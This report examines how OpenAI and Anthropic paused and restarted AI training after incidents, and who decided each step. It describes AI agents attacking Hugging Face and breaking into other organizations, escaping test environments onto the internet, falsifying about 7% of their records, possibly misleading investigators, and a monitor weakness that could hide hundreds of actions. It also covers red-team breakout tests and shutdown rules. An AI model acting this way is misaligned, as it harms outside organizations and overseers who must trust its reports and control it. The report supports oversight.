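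The agreement covered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated, or whether its planned fixes would be enough. The investigators could help the public understand the attack, but they had no mandate to say whether OpenAI should restart training.

The investigators had planned to spend only two days at the company. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of individual agents, which it had chosen by searching for signs of a break-in. During a later visit by the investigators, it gave them another 1,196, covering the agents that had used the message board. With the extra time and data, they revised their report substantially. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a less accurate account and might not have known it.

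Some of the evidence was also unreliable. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified parts of what they appeared to have done, although the investigators found only small, obvious experiments. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they had to rely on AI agents to analyze much of it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote in August that the analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

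The investigators couldn't run the main model behind the attack either. OpenAI had quarantined it and told them its own researchers had no access. The quarantine was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the model would behave the same way again.

### The August pause

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided case by case which work could resume and gave safety research priority for the new, more secure systems. Smaller training runs had already resumed when OpenAI announced the pause on August 18.

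The outside investigators published their findings on August 26. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest training run two days later, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Neither announcement identifies who ordered the pause or approved the restart, or mentions any role for the board committee that can halt releases.

OpenAI also wrote the new requirements during the pause. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company should stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" level of danger until it has suitable safeguards. But Not For Private Gain points out that the framework had never specified safeguards for that level, although OpenAI now believed its Astra model might have reached it. A monitoring board sets its stopping boundaries before the trial starts so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results, whereas the people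 at OpenAI who wanted to resume training could choose the standard they would have to meet.

The pause was still costly, which suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously. Experts told Fortune that just the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

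In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It also adopted a form of provisional halt, in which staff should pause the activity after the most serious kind of alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

When an agent in training reached a public chatbot on September 20, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff should have followed the 30-minute rule and either paused the run much sooner or shown that the alert was false. If the alert was less serious, the rule did not cover an agent that had escaped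 onto the internet.

OpenAI used the wider pause that followed to test its defenses by having teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents escaped their test environments and reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company justified restarting by saying it had fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet undetected. OpenAI resumed training on October 1.

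This was better evidence than OpenAI had before its July restart, because this time the company had looked for failures instead of only repairing the one it knew about. But OpenAI designed the test, judged the results and decided what was good enough. It did not announce the restart until October 23, so for three weeks outsiders had no reason to ask for the evidence.

The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported on their summer pilot at OpenAI. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

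OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September based on its own safety tests. Mint reports that the company had to weigh making the model more persistent against the risk of unauthorized actions. This is a rare public example of a developer rejecting its own model before any outsider had publicly objected. Cancelling the release was also easier than stopping a system already in use, because no customer depended on the model yet.

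### Anthropic's halted evaluations

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In a post on August 31, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Anthropic made these decisions itself. Its policy on outside reviews covers only risk reports, so neither the halt nor the restart required one. The METR staff now embedded at Anthropic could examine the evidence for a future restart and publish what they find, but they could not delay the restart.

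| Pause | Who decided to stop | What outsiders could examine | Who decided to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Records of the agents, mostly from July 7 to 13, but not the planned fixes | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI | No outside check of the restart announced | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No outside review of the decision announced | Not applicable |
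| Anthropic, summer | Anthropic | No outside review required | Anthropic |

### What a restart reviewer would need

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR described what independent investigators would need to find the cause of such an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists complete records, interviews with staff, the ability to run every model involved, and a way to search the training data for similar behavior. Investigators could also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behavior disappears, though this would take longer.

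METR also suggested starting with a narrower investigation that could establish the basic facts quickly. A company could use those facts to decide how far a halt should extend, and wait for the deeper investigation before restarting its riskiest work. OpenAI already restarts smaller runs before larger ones, so it could give reviewers the results of the small runs and wait for their report before starting the largest one.

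Reviewers also need the company to save the evidence before it repairs anything. When OpenAI rebuilt its server in July, it accidentally erased the agents' messages. Requiring staff to copy all records before repairing a system would add some delay, but it would let reviewers see what the system had been doing before it stopped.
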